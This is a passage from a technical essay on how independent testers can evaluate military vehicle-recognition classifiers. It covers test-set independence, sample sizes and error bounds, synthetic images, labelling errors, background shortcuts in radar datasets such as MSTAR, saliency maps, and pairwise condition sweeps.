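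- Vehicle: two T-72s can differ in side skirts, fuel tanks or damage, and a program may have learned one vehicle's peculiarities.
- Sensor: each unit has its own noise and settings, and these can change after a repair.

If the claim covers only one model of radar, the test should use another unit of that model. A program that will only monitor one gate can be tested at that gate, but the test must use new days and new vehicles.

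Strict separation uses up a lot of data. Suppose a developer has images of ten vehicles at each of ten sites, and reserves three vehicles and three sites for testing. Only 9 of the 100 combinations have both a reserved vehicle and a reserved site, and 49 have neither. The other 42 have one but not the other and must be left out. This is one reason for testers to collect their own images instead of dividing up the developer's. Sometimes vehicles can't be separated, for instance if an army has captured only one enemy launcher. Testers then have to state that their result covers only that launcher and that extending it to others of its type is an assumption.

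### How many cases a limit needs

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 4.9%, and it is lower still for any higher error rate. After an error-free test, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An error-free test therefore supports a claim of "below 1%" with 300 cases and "below 0.1%" with 3,000.

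In the launcher claim, the 0.1% limit covers buses alone and applies separately to two ranges of depression angle. To support it, the program must classify 3,000 independent bus cases in each range, 6,000 in all, without error. The limit on missed launchers is 10%, so 30 launchers in each range are enough if the program finds them all. The smaller number helps the tester because launchers are much harder to photograph than buses.

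If the program does make errors, the bound rises and the test has to be larger:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 |
| 12 | 19.4/n | about 19,400 |

The tester has to choose the number of test images, n, before the test. Someone who keeps adding images until the result looks good will eventually pass some classifiers whose error rate is above the limit.

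The smallest possible test, which allows no errors on 3,000 buses, can also easily fail a good program. A program with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. If the test instead uses 20,000 buses and allows up to 12 errors, that program has a 79% chance of passing, while a program exactly at the limit has only a 4% chance. A supplier who is confident in the program should therefore want a larger test.

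The tester may also want to know how low the error rate could be, which requires an interval with two ends. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. If the observed rate is q and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the confusion matrix in the previous section, the program missed 10 of 250 launchers, so q is 4%. The formula gives an interval from 2.2% to 7.2%, so sensitivity is between about 93% and 98%. This supports a claim that sensitivity is at least 90%. If the program had missed 1 of 25 launchers, q would still be 4%, but the interval would run from 0.7% to 19.5%, which would not support that claim.

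### Frames that repeat each other

These calculations assume independent cases. Near-duplicates within the test set make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 30 frames of one bus are closer to one case than to 30. Near-duplicates shared between training and test data instead raise the score itself.

A common correction is to divide the number of frames by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r

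where m is the number of frames per track and r is the correlation between errors in the same track. At r = 0, an error in one frame tells you nothing about the others. At r = 1, the program gets either every frame of a track right or every frame wrong.

Take an invented test with 3,000 frames from 100 tracks of 30 frames each, and let r be 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 frames are worth about 194 independent cases. If the program makes no errors, the upper bound is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent cases. The bound depends heavily on r:

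| r | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Testers can estimate r from how the errors cluster. In the earlier example of 100 filmed buses, r is 1 if the errors fill all 300 frames of one bus, and about 0 if they affect three frames of every bus. If there are no errors, there is no clustering to measure, so testers have to assume a value for r. They could take it from an earlier test of a similar program. The cautious choice is r = 1, which amounts to counting tracks.

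Longer recordings hardly help. With r at 0.5, filming each vehicle for ten times as long raises the number of cases from 194 to 199, and the number cannot exceed 200 however long the recordings are. Filming another 100 vehicles would double the original 194.

Tracks can be correlated too. Suppose the 100 tracks come from five sites, with 20 tracks each, and the correlation between tracks at the same site is 0.2. Even if each track counts as one case, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves about 21 independent cases and an upper bound of roughly 13%. Similarly, if we want to use MSTAR to estimate how well a program would recognise other vehicles of the same types, and assume a correlation of just 0.1 between images of one vehicle, the 3,203 test images are equivalent to about 135 independent cases.

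The design effect is an approximation, especially when errors are very rare. It is still far better than treating every frame as new evidence.

### Synthetic images

A tester who can't photograph enough launchers may want to simulate them. The DoD manual allows synthetic images in the independent test set, but test plans must state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic. The distinction matters because a simulator adds its own error, which doesn't shrink as the number of images grows.

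Camus and colleagues give a recent measure of this error. They simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles using 3D models from the internet, and trained networks only on these images. The networks reached 87% accuracy on the 3,203 measured MSTAR test images. They also made synthetic counterparts of those 3,203 images, at the same angles, on each of nine simulated ground surfaces. To mimic the gap between simulation and reality, they added small changes calculated to mislead a network. Average accuracy on the synthetic images was still 93.6%. A tester with only the synthetic images would have estimated the error rate at 6.4%, about half the 13% on measured images.

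The nine synthetic sets contain 28,827 images in total. If the images were independent, the interval around 93.6% would extend only about 0.3 points either way, and the measured accuracy would lie far outside it.

Borrowing the developer's simulator is especially risky. Camus and colleagues trained networks on one type of simulated ground. The networks scored 93.0% on synthetic test images with the same type of ground, and about 3.7 points lower on other types. Testers who use the developer's settings may reproduce the developer's assumptions and miss such a drop.

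The best way to check synthetic images is to make copies of measured images the tester already has, matching the vehicle, angle and ground as closely as possible, and then run the classifier on both. The tester should compare accuracy for each class, because a simulator could make tanks too easy to identify and trucks too hard, and these errors could cancel out in the overall accuracy. The tester should also count how often the classifier gives both images in a pair the same label. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, recommend recording how faithfully each model represents the system and its surroundings, and measuring how the differences affect performance.

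Longford (2018), in *Experiments in Synthetic Data*, carried out a small version of this check for the research group Forensic Architecture. He started with a real photograph of a tank that a public classifier scored at 98.5%, built a digital copy of the scene, and compared the scores under different rendering settings. He also plotted the classifier's outputs for real and synthetic images on the same chart. In scenes without obstacles, the synthetic tanks appeared slightly to one side of the real ones, which he took as a possible sign of artificial bias. Testers can run this check on a public classifier without access to the one they are judging.

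Matched pairs of synthetic and measured images can make a simulator look too good if they match too closely. SAMPLE, a public set of such pairs for radar, covers only azimuths from 10 to 80 degrees. Its makers also built their simulations from detailed records of the actual vehicles, and nobody will have such records for an enemy's launcher. Networks trained on SAMPLE's synthetic images have scored almost 95% on its measured ones, but Camus and colleagues report that the figure dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable set-up.

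Subtracting the 6.6-point gap from a synthetic result may not correct it, because the gap could be different for snow, damage or camouflage, where there are no measured images to compare. Testers should therefore use measured images to decide whether a program meets its limits. Synthetic images can still show how the program behaves in conditions that nobody can photograph, but they are weaker evidence, and testers should report them separately.

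### Wrong labels

Labelling errors unrelated to the program usually lower its score. If a program is 99% accurate and 2% of the labels are wrong at random, it will appear to be about 97% accurate. This matters little for a 10% limit, but it can make a 0.1% limit impossible to check. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 vehicles labelled as non-launchers really are launchers. A program that finds 90% of launchers will report 13 or 14 of them, and these will count as false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate is then about 0.45%, more than four times the limit, even if every vehicle the program reported was a launcher.

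Testers naturally recheck the images where the program and the label disagree, but they should also recheck a random sample of the images where the two agree, using people who see neither the old label nor the program's output. Rechecking only the disagreements removes the labelling mistakes that counted against the program and keeps the ones that counted in its favour, such as a launcher that both the program and the labeller called a truck.

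Liu and colleagues labelled their vehicles from ordinary photographs and records of where each one stood. The work took 14 labellers and two inspectors about four months. Testers can't do this for targets they don't control. Public collections of ship images, for example, can take their labels from ship-tracking systems, and Liu and colleagues describe wrong labels in those collections as a significant challenge.

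Even with these records, they couldn't label some heavily hidden vehicles. Leaving such vehicles out can raise the score, just as an exception for camouflage nets can, so the tester should report how many vehicles the test omits and why.

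## Checking whether the score comes from the target or its surroundings

A test on independent, correctly labelled images shows how often a classifier is right, but not which part of the image its answers depend on. If every launcher in the test stood on gravel and every truck on grass, a program that could only recognise gravel would get a perfect score. The gravel is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but isn't part of the target.

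### The tank story

The most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network learned from half of a set of photographs and labelled the other half perfectly, but on new photographs it did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

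In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern looked for the source of this story and found no version that led back to an original report. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs and whose tanks they showed. They also differ on whether clouds, shadows, the time of day or the film development distinguished the photographs with tanks from the rest. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he told it in his book of the same year.

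The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a 1964 paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. There is no record that their system failed, and Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so Fredkin's objection may not have applied.

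Gwern recommends using real cases instead, such as one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to classify the photographs by the bubbles rather than the insects.

Gwern also doubts that such failures are common or serious today. Developers now vary the brightness of training images and usually start from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. These practices make a pure brightness shortcut less likely, but they don't remove every shortcut. The radar networks described below used the ground even though their developers had taken similar precautions.

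### Why training produces shortcuts

Training reinforces any feature that raises the correct label's score. Suppose 95% of the launchers in a training set stand on gravel, and only 5% of the other vehicles do. The rule "gravel means launcher" is then right 95% of the time. If gravel is also easier to detect than the shape of a launch tube, the network may well learn the gravel rule first.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the researchers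 moved the shapes around.

No test on images with the original arrangement could have revealed the problem, because all three rules give the same answers on those images. A tester has to break the link between the feature and the label, for example by putting a star where the moons used to be.

Two networks with the same test score can also depend on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. The average accuracy was 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies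 of the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about 11 points on the pixelated images and by less than one point on the standard ones.

The effect depends on what the tester changes. When D'Amour and colleagues altered the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. But the standard score didn't predict which of the 50 networks would do well on the altered images. So if a supplier retrains a classifier, even on the same data and with the same accuracy, the tester has to repeat the checks for shortcuts. These checks are also a good way to choose among a supplier's versions with equal accuracy.

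### What the ground reveals in radar images

Shaya measured how much the ground alone reveals about the vehicle in the two radar collections described earlier, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. In one version of the images, Shaya set every pixel in a square around the vehicle to zero, which left only the background. In another, Shaya kept the square and set everything outside it to zero. The square was the same size for every image in a given version, so it couldn't reveal the size of the vehicle. Shaya then trained a separate ConvNeXt network on each version and tested it on images masked in the same way. The accuracies are averages over three training runs:

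| Test | Full image | Vehicle masked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the mask covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. The network received only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide and still identified the right vehicle almost three times out of four. With a 64 by 64 mask, which left more of the nearby ground visible, it was right 74.9% of the time, so the useful information wasn't confined to the ground right next to the vehicle.

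According to Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, the collectors often recorded all the images of a vehicle type against the same background, so the ground predicts the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the MSTAR scenes are all flat grassland, but that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can change the radar echo. The vehicles also stood in the same positions in the training and test images, so a network may partly be recognising the same patch of grass.

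The accuracies for "vehicle masked out" and "vehicle only" add up to far more than 100% because, in many images, either part is enough to identify the vehicle. The vehicle-only images were also about 60% shadow and ground, because Shaya kept a square of 64 by 64 pixels and an MSTAR vehicle is roughly 40 by 40. A stricter experiment still suggests that the vehicle is enough. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) kept only the central 40 by 40 pixels, and their two networks were more accurate than on wider views.

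In ATRNet-STAR, the vehicle isn't always in the centre, so the position of the mask might give away the class. To check this, Shaya trained a network on the outline of the mask alone, with no radar data. It reached 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so the position explains very little of the 63.3%. (The 90.8% for full images is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues reported for a ConvNeXt because Shaya used fewer training images.)

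The results for new scenes matter most to a buyer. In these scenes the network did better when most of the ground was hidden, whether the setting was the city, the factory or the woodland. What it had learned about the ground in the old scenes was misleading in the new ones. But hiding most of the ground recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the network lost when the scene changed. Vehicle-only accuracy also fell, from 94.7% on held-back images from the training scenes to 30.8%. The new scenes were harder, and the ground that remained inside the square may also have contributed.

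Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On full MSTAR images, it tied with ConvNeXt at 99.1%. Shaya then trained new versions of both networks on images with the vehicle masked out, and SARATR-X scored 79.2% to ConvNeXt's 73.3%. This shows that SARATR-X can learn more from the ground when it has nothing else to learn from. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, which is plausible, but the test didn't measure how much the networks trained on full images rely on it.

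Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR for over twenty years. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods scored highly by using the ground that the training and test images shared. Schumacher and Schiller confirmed this in 2005 and warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network using only the ground in the images, and it was right more than 40% of the time. Despite these findings, researchers kept using the standard MSTAR score as their main measure of progress.

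### Testing the dataset and testing the delivered system

Shaya's procedure tests the dataset by training new networks on masked images. It shows whether a network could score well without recognising the target. The tester needs the training images but not the supplier's classifier. If accuracy is high from the background alone, a good score on that dataset is weak evidence that any classifier recognises the vehicles.

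To find out whether a particular classifier uses the background, the tester has to send it altered images and see whether its answers change. This requires only queries, so it works on a black box.

The two audits can give different results. Peng and colleagues trained six networks on MSTAR in the usual way, then tested them on images that placed the same vehicles and their shadows on different ground. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 points. They then retrained the networks on a mixture of the original images and copies with blank or random backgrounds. Changing the ground now lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and accuracy on the original images was at most 1.3 points lower than before. An audit of the dataset would have found the same shortcut in both cases, but the networks depended on it only before retraining. A buyer who finds a shortcut can reasonably ask the supplier to retrain the classifier.

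### Why blanking out the background can mislead

The simplest test is to black out the background and see whether the classifier still recognises the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues did this in 2021 with a trained MSTAR classifier, and Shaya reports that its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Blacking out the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%. The ground seems to have mattered almost as much as the vehicle.

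But the classifier was not trained on images of vehicles surrounded by pure black, and it may fail simply because the image is unfamiliar. Black also looks like shadow in radar images, which is why Li and colleagues filled the missing regions with random noise. The tester therefore can't tell whether an error on a blacked-out image comes from the loss of a shortcut or from the blacking out itself.

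The results of Peng and colleagues show how much this matters. They replaced the ground either with black or with real ground from another radar image by the same sensor. Subtracting the losses they report from the original accuracy gives these figures for the six ordinary networks:

| Network | Original image | Other real ground | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 50.3% | 42.4% |
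| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 23.4% | 10.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 33.2% | 14.2% |

Replacing the background with black lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 points more than replacing it with real ground. With a black background, ShuffleNetV2 did no better than guessing, although the vehicle and its shadow were intact. Shaya found that networks trained on vehicle-only images can reach 98.5% accuracy, so the vehicle contains enough information. Random noise isn't a safe replacement either, because it lowered accuracy less than real ground did for five of the six networks. A tester who used it would usually have underestimated how much a network relied on the background.

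Querying the classifier with realistic ground is better because it resembles the ground in the images the classifier will be used on. The table also shows underspecification in radar networks. A-ConvNet and MobileNetV2 are almost equally accurate on the original images, but A-ConvNet is 17 points more accurate on other ground.

### Separating the background from the pasting

Pasting a vehicle onto a new background can cause errors that have nothing to do with shortcuts, even if the background is realistic. The cutout leaves edges, and the vehicle may be too bright for its new surroundings, so the tester needs a control for these effects.

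Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test of this kind from ordinary photographs of nine classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, and also onto a background from a random class. Both versions contain the marks of pasting, but only the random background breaks the link with the label. A standard network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. The first drop, of 13.9 points, came with the pasting, and the further 6.0 points came from the change to a random class. Someone who compared only the original and random versions would wrongly attribute the whole 19.9-point drop to the background.

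Newer networks are still sensitive to the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto photographs whose usual contents ranged from closely to distantly related to the object. Across 35 networks, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most closely related backgrounds to the least related. The fall was gradual, so a test with one mildly unusual background can miss most of the effect. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with buildings or other human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. A tester should therefore use many backgrounds and report the results for each kind.

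With radar images, the tester should move the shadow together with the vehicle, because the shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle's shape. According to Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% accuracy on MSTAR from shadows alone. The new ground should come from the same sensor at the same depression angle. The tester should also control its brightness, because when Peng and colleagues left the ground in place and made it only 3 decibels brighter or darker, the six ordinary networks lost between 24 and 73 points. If the tester can get access to the vehicle, it is best to park it on both kinds of ground and record it from the same angles, which avoids pasting.

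It also helps to send the classifier images of the ground with no vehicle. A single result proves nothing, since the classifier may have no "unknown" label. But if it labels 70% of empty images from the launcher site as "launcher" and 10% of those from the truck site, the ground is clearly affecting its labels.

### A paired test on 1,000 targets

Suppose a tester has independent images of 1,000 targets and pastes each target onto two backgrounds. One is a new patch of the kind of ground on which that class usually stood in the training data. The other is a foreign kind of ground. Both versions contain the marks of pasting, so the comparison includes the control that Xiao and colleagues used. The invented results are:

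| | Right on foreign ground | Wrong on foreign ground |
|---|---|---|
| Right on usual ground | 700 | 220 |
| Wrong on usual ground | 30 | 50 |

The classifier correctly identifies 920 targets (92%) on the usual ground and 730 (73%) on the foreign ground, a drop of 19 percentage points.

The 700 targets that it gets right both times and the 50 that it gets wrong both times don't affect the drop. It depends only on the b = 220 targets that the classifier lost and the c = 30 that it gained: (220 − 30) / 1,000 = 19%. For n pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

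1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(250 − 36.1) / 1,000, or 2.9 points, so the true drop is probably between 16 and 22 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation. If the 1,000 images show only 50 different vehicles, the margin is wider, for the same reason that 30 frames of one bus don't count as 30 cases.

Pairing improves the precision only a little in this example. If the tester had used a separate set of 1,000 targets for each background, the margin would have been 3.2 points. The main advantage of pairing is that the tester can see which answers changed. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reporting only the two averages hides much of this information. Accuracies of 92% and 73% could mean that the classifier lost 190 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 270 and gained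 80, which would make it much more erratic.

The tester should look at the wrong labels on the 220 lost targets. Suppose the foreign ground is where trucks stood in the training data, and the classifier calls 180 of the 220 targets trucks. That is strong evidence that it uses the ground to identify trucks. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes, the new ground may just make the vehicles harder to see. The tester should also check the confidence scores of the 700 targets that were still labeled correctly. Wei and colleagues point out that a label can stay correct while its confidence falls below the threshold. The operator would then lose an automatic answer, although the measured accuracy would be the same.

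A classifier that shows this kind of drop may still be acceptable. People use context too, and a vehicle on a launch pad is more likely to be a launcher. If the claim covers only the usual kind of ground, the classifier should pass or fail on the 92%. But an enemy chooses where to park its launchers. Once it learns that the classifier depends on gravel, it can move them onto grass, which is much easier than disguising them. For a military classifier, I would want the claim to cover any ground the enemy could easily reach.

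A small drop is also limited evidence, since it only rules out a strong dependence on the backgrounds the tester tried. The classifier could still be using the sensor's noise, the file format or something else the tester didn't change.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the regions of an image that influenced the classifier's output, usually with brighter colours for more influence. It may point to a shortcut the tester hadn't suspected. Dietterich discovered the bubbles in his insect photographs this way.

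Some methods need only queries. The simplest is to cover a small patch of the image, record how much the confidence falls, and repeat this across the whole image. For a 128 by 128 image and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time, this takes 225 queries. The tester needs the confidence score, because a label alone shows only whether the answer changed. Most of the other common methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, trace the output back through the network, so a tester without the weights can't use them. If the supplier presents maps made with these methods as evidence, the tester has to trust the supplier's work.

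A tester can also use queries to measure the influence of whole regions. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "launcher" is 0.90 for the full image, 0.70 if only the vehicle is visible, 0.40 if only the ground is visible and 0.10 if neither is. Adding the vehicle raises the confidence by 0.60 when the ground is hidden and by 0.50 when it is visible, or 0.55 on average. Adding the ground raises it by 0.30 when the vehicle is hidden and by 0.20 when it is visible, or 0.25 on average. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The ground's share of that rise is 0.25 / 0.80, or 31%.

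Li and colleagues applied this method to eight MSTAR networks, dividing each image into vehicle, shadow and ground. The ground's share was 38% for ResNet50 and 50% for ConvNeXtTiny, although both had a test accuracy of about 98%. These shares depend on what fills the missing regions, so they have the same weakness as blacking out the background. Li and colleagues used raw scores, which a finished product may not show, but Peng and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with confidence scores.

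Maps based on the internals can be seriously misleading. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, they added a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful shortcut. For others, they either added it to half of each class, which made it useless, or left it out. They used five popular methods to make maps for test images with and without the watermark. All five marked the watermark strongly, even for networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

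This is a particular concern for radar because a vehicle's metal corners are usually the brightest points in the image, so such a map might mark the vehicle even if the network mostly used the ground. Such maps can also mark the ground. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and concluded that it relied on the ground for six of the ten classes, which agrees with the results of the background swaps.

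When explanation methods disagree, it is hard to know which one to believe. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six methods on the same radar network and finds that Grad-CAM sometimes marks the background. It treats this as a flaw of Grad-CAM and prefers methods that mark the vehicle. But if the network uses the background, a correct map should mark it. Judging the maps by whether they fall on the target assumes that the network relies on the target, which is what the tester wants to find out.

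Maps can also miss a shortcut completely. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to rely on a small patch planted in its training images. It mislabelled a picture of a sheep that didn't contain the patch, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The error was caused by the patch's absence, which no map of that picture could show.

People don't necessarily notice the problem even when a map contains a clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using various explanations. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told what shortcut to look for. The study also found that maps could suggest a shortcut where none existed, and that they worked poorly for subtle ones such as a blurred background. *Explainer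 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. There is also some encouraging evidence for methods that need only queries. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests a method that hides recognisable parts of an image. The more a network depended on a planted shortcut, the less importance the method gave to the real features, as it should.

Adebayo and colleagues tested which networks used a shortcut by adding it to images that didn't have it and counting how often the label switched to the matching class. They called a network dependent on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. A tester can run the same check on a black box without making any maps. If maps are available, they are most useful for deciding what to alter. For example, if the maps for launchers often mark tyre tracks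 beside the vehicle, the tester can add similar tracks to pictures of trucks and count how many the classifier labels as launchers.

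## Measuring performance under changed conditions

Putting a vehicle on different ground changes one condition. In use, the viewing angle, the weather and the sensor change too, often at once. To find out how much each change matters, a tester runs a condition sweep, measuring accuracy at a series of settings chosen in advance.

### Changing one factor at a time

The tester starts by listing everything that can vary within the claim's operating conditions, and picks a few settings for each factor, including the most extreme ones the claim allows. For a classifier that works on camera images, the list might be:

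- depression angle: 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees
- scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone or bare soil
- weather: clear, rain or fog
- sensor: unit A or unit B

The tester then chooses a baseline, say 15 degrees, bare soil, clear weather and sensor A, and changes one factor at a time. That adds 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10 settings to the baseline. Testing 300 independent cases at each of the 11 settings takes 3,300 cases. If the vehicles and everything else stay the same, the changed factor is the only likely cause of a drop in accuracy, unlike in the Air Force's missile test, where three things changed together.

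Changing one factor at a time doesn't show what happens when two factors change together. Suppose accuracy is 95% at the baseline, 90% in fog and 88% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees. If the two losses added up, accuracy at 60 degrees in fog would be 83%. But it could be 60%, because the fog may hide the details the program needs at a steep angle. The extra loss of 23 points is an interaction, and the tester can find it only by testing the combination.

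### Covering every pair of settings

The four factors make 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. At 300 cases each, testing them all takes 36,000 cases. A pairwise design needs far fewer cases because it includes every pair of settings at least once, such as fog with woodland or sensor B with 45 degrees, but not every combination of three or four.

The smallest possible pairwise design has at least as many combinations as the two largest numbers of settings multiplied together, as Colbourn, a mathematician, notes in a survey of such designs. Here that is 5 × 4 = 20, because each of the 20 pairs of scene and angle needs a combination of its own. This design reaches the minimum:

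| | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | clear, A | rain, B | fog, A | clear, B |
| Factory | rain, B | fog, A | clear, B | rain, A |
| Woodland | fog, A | clear, B | rain, A | fog, B |
| Sandstone | clear, B | rain, A | fog, B | clear, A |
| Bare soil | rain, A | fog, B | clear, A | rain, B |

Every row and every column contains all three weather conditions and both sensors, and each sensor appears in each weather condition. At 300 cases per combination, the test needs 6,000 cases, a sixth of the number needed to test every combination.

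This smaller design includes only 80 of the 154 combinations of three settings that the four factors allow. For example, it tests fog at 15 degrees only with sensor A, so it can't reveal whether the program fails on sensor B's images in those conditions. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations of all four factors, or 18,000 cases.

The results are also harder to interpret. The design tests the city at 30 degrees only in rain and with sensor B. If accuracy is low there, the tester has to run more tests, changing one factor at a time, to find out why.

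Pairwise designs come from software testing, where the evidence for them is good. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 showed that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which pairwise testing could have identified between 50% and 97% of faults, so it might miss up to half of them even in ordinary software.

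It's unclear whether these figures apply to classifiers. A typical software fault occurs whenever specific conditions are met, such as an altitude of zero and a low volume, while a classifier's accuracy can decline gradually as several factors change. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers usually combine these designs with other techniques, such as random sampling. In the example, a tester could add 20 random combinations from the 100 that the design leaves out.

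A tester with 6,000 cases could also run 50 in each of the 120 combinations. Each angle would still get 1,500 cases, as in the pairwise design. Fifty cases without an error only support an error rate below about 6%, so they can't confirm a strict limit for one combination, but they would expose a collapse in accuracy. Pairwise designs are therefore most useful when each combination is hard to set up, for instance if someone has to drive to a forest and wait for fog. If the tester can change the conditions on a computer, it makes more sense to test every combination.

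### Reporting the curve

The result of a sweep should be a curve or a table, with the number of cases and the margin of error at each point. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network to read upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones:

| Rotation | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
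|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

The average is 54%, which is of little use. The table shows that the network works well up to 15 degrees of rotation, loses most of its accuracy by 45, and is nearly useless beyond that. If the pass mark were 90%, the buyer could accept the network for rotations up to 15 degrees. The exact limit is between 15 and 30 degrees, and finding it would take more tests in that range.

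Cody and colleagues also compared the conditions in the test data with those in the training data. They described each image by four factors, including the digit and how much ink it contained, and checked whether each pair of settings had occurred in training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 18% on images with at least one new pair. One of the factors came from a second network that grouped similar images, and in initial experiments without that factor, they found no correlation between coverage and error. So the method works only if the tester picks factors that affect the classifier. Handwritten digits are simple, but a tester who has the training data can easily make the same comparison for vehicles. If the pairwise design above contains 71 pairs and the training data includes 60 of them, the tester should report the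 results for the other 11 separately.

### The gap between training and test angles

Shaya used ATRNet-STAR to measure how much accuracy a radar classifier loses at a depression angle it wasn't trained on. Shaya trained ConvNeXt networks on each of the 14 possible selections of one, two or three of the collection's four angles, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every selection had 230 images per class, divided equally among its angles. Otherwise, a network trained at three angles would also have had three times as many images as one trained at a single angle, and the effect of more angles couldn't have been separated from the effect of more images.

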